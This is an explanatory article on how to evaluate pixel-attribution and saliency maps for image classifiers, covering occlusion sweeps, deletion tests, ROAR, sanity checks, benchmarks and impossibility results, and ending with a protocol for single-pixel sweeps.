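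Chanchal and colleagues pasted each pixel set onto 100 plain coloured backgrounds and counted how often the model still predicted the original class. They report average gains of 30–40% for deactivation over the other methods. No single fill value was consistently the best alternative. When they pasted the sets from deactivation onto photographs of other classes, which contain competing evidence, the model predicted the original class only about 20% of the time, even for sets required to retain 90% of the original confidence.

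The method needs access to the network's internals and currently works only for convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues also describe a problem they call leakage, in which a unit at the edge of a masked region receives both masked and unmasked pixels and the method can't separate their effects. This makes the method a poor fit for single-pixel sweeps. The experiments used a threshold of zero, which keeps every unit that receives any unmasked input. A filter that covers several pixels always receives some of the masked pixel's visible neighbours, so masking one pixel would switch off hardly any units.

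Deactivation avoids choosing a pixel value, but it assumes that an activation of zero means "nothing here" inside the network. Zero may not be neutral, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found when they set neurons to zero in Casper's puzzle network.

### What should removing a pixel mean?

Each of these methods combines two choices: how to alter or ignore part of the input, and how to combine the resulting changes in output. Decker and colleagues cite *Explaining by Removing* (2021) for this general description. In that paper, Covert, Lundberg and Lee propose a unified framework for such explanations. On this view, a black pixel, a plausible colour and an inactive unit are different definitions of removal, and they can give different maps even when every calculation is correct.

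Suppose two pixels are both 0 in half of the images and both 1 in the rest. The classifier's score is the value of pixel 1, so pixel 2 has no effect. In the image to be explained, both pixels are 1.

| Replacement | Sweep (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Shapley values (pixel 1, pixel 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Values from other images | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |
| Values that fit the remaining pixel | 0, 0 | ¼, ¼ |

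The last row uses the only realistic replacement. When pixel 1 is missing, pixel 2 shows that the missing value must have been 1, so the sweep puts the same value back and the score doesn't change. The Shapley calculation also hides both pixels at once, which lowers the average score to ½. Revealing either pixel then raises it to 1, so the two get equal credit, although the classifier never uses pixel 2.

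Supporters of realistic replacements can answer that the first two rows rely on images in which the two pixels differ, and no real image is like that. A network's response to such an image may depend on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. The result from realistic replacements is also correct about information, because pixel 1 contains none that pixel 2 lacks. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a similar pair of features and connect it to a wider debate about whether explanations should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

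Critics reply that a realistic fill brings in assumptions from outside the classifier. Picard and colleagues imagine a network that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. An inpainting model would replace covered snow with more snow, so the score would barely change. It would also replace the dog with snow, which could raise the score. The map would make the snow look irrelevant and the dog look like evidence against "husky", even though the network relies only on the snow. Chanchal and colleagues add that a generator is another black box.

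An experimenter can avoid the husky problem by choosing the new content instead of asking only for something that fits. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did this when they replaced the backgrounds in seal images with beaches, deserts and offices. Many of the resulting scenes were unrealistic, but they directly tested whether the detector needed the original background.

For a single-pixel sweep, a fixed replacement value is usually better. "Setting this pixel to black lowers the logit by 0.2" is a precise and repeatable statement about the classifier, however unusual the altered image may be. Part of that change may come from the black dot itself, so 0.2 is not necessarily the amount of evidence the pixel held for the class. Repeating the sweep with white, and with the average of each pixel's neighbours, shows how much the result depends on the replacement.

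Large masks need more caution because black squares alone can determine the classifier's answer. A realistic fill is better for measuring how much the visible object contributes, provided someone looks at the filled images to confirm that the object is gone. But testing how a dead camera pixel would affect the classifier requires setting the pixel to black, since a fill that blends in would hide the fault.

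## How can a map be checked?

A reader can check the statement "setting this pixel to black lowers the logit by 0.2" by setting the pixel to black again and measuring the logit. Readers usually want more from a map, such as a correct record of the model's responses, a way to predict what the model will do under other changes, or help finding a fault.

A sweep measures the responses directly, so it reports them correctly unless the program has a bug. Running the program on a weighted sum with known weights should expose common bugs, such as a flipped sign or a failure to restore a pixel. Only experiments can show whether the map predicts responses to other changes or helps anyone.

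### The deletion test

The usual way to test a map's predictions is the deletion test, also called pixel flipping. It removes parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the classifier's score falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a version for colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values in the map.
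2. Fill the top-ranked square with random pixel values and record the score.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the drop in score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image and L removals it is:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × the sum, for k from 0 to L, of [S(x) − S(x after k removals)]

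Suppose an image has a score of 1.0, and removing regions A, B and C lowers the score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, regardless of the order of removal.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.425 |
| C, B, A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.275 |
| Average of all six orders | 1.0, 0.77, 0.53, 0.3 | 0.35 |

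Every order ends with the same altered image, so the AOPC depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map that gives three pixels the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same AOPC as one that gives them 9, 8 and 7. A random order gets 0.35 here, and an AOPC is hard to interpret without that baseline.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best on all three collections. It passes the score back through the network in shares that add up to the total. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network had learned from a different collection, and Samek and colleagues think its gradients were less meaningful on unfamiliar photographs.

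### Why the test favours a sweep

The deletion test is partly circular for a map made by a sweep. If the test removes one pixel at a time and uses the sweep's own replacement value, the drop at its first step is the largest value in the map, so no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the sweep's ranking is the best possible at every step.

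The later steps of the test provide new information because they depend on how pixels act together. In these steps, Integrated Gradients overtook one-pixel occlusion on the handwritten 0 that Ancona and colleagues studied.

Changing the replacement value removes the built-in advantage. In the earlier three-pixel classifier, the erasing map ranks pixel 1 first, with a value of +2. If the deletion test fills pixels with ink instead of erasing them, its first step changes nothing, because pixel 1 is already full. The map still correctly shows the effect of erasing, but this test measures the effect of filling in.

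### Rankings that change with the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the details of the test matter. They ran it on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. They also ran it both by removing the most important parts first, which should make the score fall quickly, and by removing the least important parts first, which should leave it high for a long time.

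The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods in one direction and 23 in the other. The table shows how three of the methods ranked, from best to worst, in four of the tests.

| | Fill taken from another photograph | Fill painted by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Least important first | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

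Integrated Gradients ranks first in two of these tests and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could pick whichever set-up favours it, so a single deletion test in a paper proposing a new method is weak evidence.

One remedy is to plot the score for both directions and use the area between the two curves. A random ranking gets 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. Using this area reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score is therefore more consistent, but the 40 tests all work by removing patches, so they could still share a flaw.

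Blücher and colleagues also measured the circularity. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each version with all four. On the combined score, the matching fill did best in three cases and fell 0.0015 short of the best in the other. A mismatched fill lowered the score by at most about 0.07. In their final comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, still above LRP at 0.35. So the match explains only part of the success of removal-based maps on removal-based tests.

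### Retraining after removal

The deletion test also has the off-distribution problem. The score may fall just because the image looks strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this flaw using masking with random noise as a comparison.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network on altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The method is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

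1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger fall in accuracy counts as a better map.

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

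They also tried an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the uninformative features first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features and started removing the informative ones.

On photographs, gradient maps and Integrated Gradients did worse under ROAR than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better, but a variant that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them did far better than random.

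These results are weaker evidence about the original classifier than they seem. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the earlier example of two identical pixels, the classifier uses only the first, so a correct map ranks that pixel at the top. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the copy and accuracy doesn't fall, which gives the correct map the worst possible result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest removing larger and larger shares of the pixels until accuracy drops. This reveals the redundancy, but not which copy the original network used.

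ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed finished maps without using the image or the network, so the smoothing couldn't add any information about the network. In the 2026 version of the paper, a simple blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later variant of ROAR that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) presented in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

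This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form connected areas, and a network can't easily infer what was in them. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. A grainy single-pixel map would therefore be at a disadvantage in this test, however accurately it described the classifier.

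### Randomising the weights

Another approach is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to all the layers at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or to a single layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't show much about what the network learned. A second check is to train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

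According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For an MNIST image of a zero, most methods gave similar-looking maps whether the network was trained on real or random labels.

A sweep runs the network itself, so its values will almost certainly change with the weights, but the map may still look similar. Suppose a weighted sum has random weights, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and we sweep a digit with 150 pixels of full ink by erasing. The map is zero at the other 634 pixels whatever the weights are. If we draw a second, independent set of weights and plot the absolute values of both maps, both look like a speckled copy of the digit, and their correlation is about 0.59. With the signs kept, the expected correlation is zero. It's therefore best to compare signed maps, and only at pixels that the sweep changed.

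*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's result depends on the images used. It proposed using images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that had done badly in the original test, highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps also looked different from those the same methods produced for a random network.

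A map can pass such a test and still be wrong. If the sweep map were multiplied by −1, every sign in it would be wrong, but it would change just as much when the weights changed.

### Images with a planted answer

The two-object images are useful because the researchers know in advance what each network should depend on. Casper's puzzle network and the crosses that Borji and Lin added to MNIST zeros are useful for the same reason.

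Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark of this kind, with one linear classification problem and three non-linear ones. They chose which pixels carried the class information, so they could check whether a map highlighted them. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random maps or an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using the classifier. Many of the maps highlighted pixels with no statistical relationship to the class.

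This result is a serious problem for anyone who uses a map to find where the class information is. It is less of a problem if the map is meant only to describe the classifier, because the benchmark counts a suppressor pixel as a mistake even when the network relies on it. The network may also use only part of the planted information. If the planted shape has ten pixels and three are enough, a correct map may show only three.

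One way to check a map is to train two networks on the same images with different labels. Suppose each image shows a digit beside a shape, and one network learns to name the digit while the other learns to name the shape. If we sweep the same image with both networks, the values on the shape should be large for the shape network and close to zero for the digit network. The pixels are the same in both sweeps, so a difference between the maps must come from the networks.

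### Which tests can be trusted?

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested the reliability of ten measures of map quality on three collections of satellite and aerial images. They applied the measures to maps from five methods, including occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. They then disturbed the images or the networks. A reliable measure should hardly change after a small disturbance and should react to one large enough to change the prediction. The table gives the measures' reliability scores, where 1 is ideal.

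| What the measure checks | Reliability of its two versions |
|---|---|
| The map stays stable when the image gets slight noise | 0.79, 0.68 |
| The map depends on the weights or the chosen class | 0.68, 0.60 |
| A few pixels account for most of the map | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Removing highlighted parts lowers the score | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Highlights lie on the labelled area | 0.52, 0.51 |

Removal did poorly partly because farmland or forest can fill a whole aerial image. In one example, covering part of a field with a black square raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The fill colour and the order of removal also mattered here. One removal test had a reliability of 0.75 when the least important parts were removed first and filled with the average colour, but 0.61 when the most important parts were removed first and filled with black.

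Occlusion had the highest average, 0.73, on a measure that correlates a map's values with the drop in score after removing pixels. That's close to how occlusion makes its map. It fell slightly behind Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on the other removal measure. Grad-CAM did best overall, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a general baseline for such images.

A measure can be reliable without identifying good maps, as Klotz and colleagues warn. They included maps of random noise, which ranked first on one of the two stability measures for two of the three collections. The noise maps also ranked first for all three collections on the measure of how much a map depends on the chosen class, because noise maps for two classes never look alike. A map should pass several tests of different kinds, and each test should include a noise map for comparison.

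### An impossibility result

There is also a mathematical limit on what some maps can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove it for methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the values for an image add up to its score minus the average score of the baseline images.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole score.

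Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about finding out how the model responds when one pixel varies within some range of its current value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black image usually does for a bright pixel. It also assumes a family of models flexible enough to behave in any chosen way within the range and continue in two linear pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

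A person who sees only the map is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling apart any two behaviours within the range, such as "the score rises with the pixel" and "the score falls". In the worst case over all the models in the family, the chances of recognising each behaviour when it occurs add up to at most 1, the same total as guessing.

A complete method's map doesn't show how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter. Suppose the score S depends on only one pixel, which has a value of 0.8, and the baseline is 0. A complete method must give that pixel the value S(0.8) − S(0). If this difference is 1, the map is the same whether the score is rising steadily at 0.8, levelled off at 0.5, or peaked at 0.5 and is now falling.

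A plain one-pixel sweep is linear in this sense but not complete, as the earlier product of two pixels showed, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover sweeps. But an erasing sweep still can't tell the three cases apart in the one-pixel example, because it also gives S(0.8) − S(0). It does show exactly what happens when the pixel goes to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change.

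The theorem describes the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They then used the maps to predict how the output would change as one feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. This was a hard test, because they tested only ten pixels per image, and most pixels in such a sample probably have tiny effects.

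*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result that holds for much simpler functions and requires only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that give values to groups of features, which supports covering patches as well as single pixels.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that running the model many times can answer a specific question better than a general-purpose map can. One of their examples is an X-ray classifier that may be relying on a watermark. We can alter the watermark in several hundred X-rays and count how often the prediction changes, instead of judging whether a heat map looks bright enough over the watermark.

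A sweep is a set of 784 direct tests, one for each pixel, all run on one image with one replacement value. It helps researchers find what is worth testing further. Without a map or some other clue, they would have no reason to test a few pixels near the bottom edge of a handwritten 1. Once they have the idea, they can test it on as many images as they like without the map.

### Do heat maps help people find faults?

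A map can pass every automatic test and still not help the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's answers and gradient-based heat maps, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale. The researchers had deliberately made some of the models defective, for example by training them on wrong labels.

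The participants failed to identify the defective models from the heat maps and relied mainly on whether the answers looked right. This is good evidence because the researchers had created the defects themselves and knew which models had them. But the study didn't include single-pixel sweeps, and you don't need a map to notice that a model keeps naming the wrong breed. A map is more useful when a model gives plausible answers for bad reasons, as with an X-ray classifier that relies on a watermark.

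### A protocol for a sweep

The following routine guards against most of these problems, and on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST it's cheap enough to use every time.

1. Write down the question, and decide which result would count as a "no".
2. Record all the logits. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, show that even a measure based on the whole set of probabilities shrinks as a two-class model becomes certain.
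3. Sweep with two replacement values, such as empty and full ink. Divide each difference by the change in the pixel so that the signs are comparable.
4. Repeat with patches of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 pixels. An area that appears only with the larger patches probably contains redundant evidence.
5. Keep the maps of single images beside any average. If some of them are negatives of others, group them before averaging.
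6. Train the network again from a different random start and sweep the same images. A pattern that disappears may be real for the first network, but it isn't something the data reliably teach.
7. Turn the pattern into a prediction and test it on images that played no part in finding it.

Testing four sizes and two replacement values at every pixel of a 28 by 28 image takes 6,272 altered runs. Repeating this for a hundred images on two networks takes about 1.25 million runs, or 21 minutes at a thousand images a second.

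Suppose we infer from the maps that a Fashion-MNIST network recognises ankle boots by the heel, as we might from one of the maps by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues. We could take 200 images of boots from outside the original sample, cover the heel in each, and record the drop in the log-odds for "ankle boot". We would then restore the heel and cover a patch of the same size higher up the boot. If the heel matters more, covering it should cause the larger drop in most of the 200 images, with both replacement values and in both networks. If it doesn't, the importance of the heel in the first map was specific to that image.
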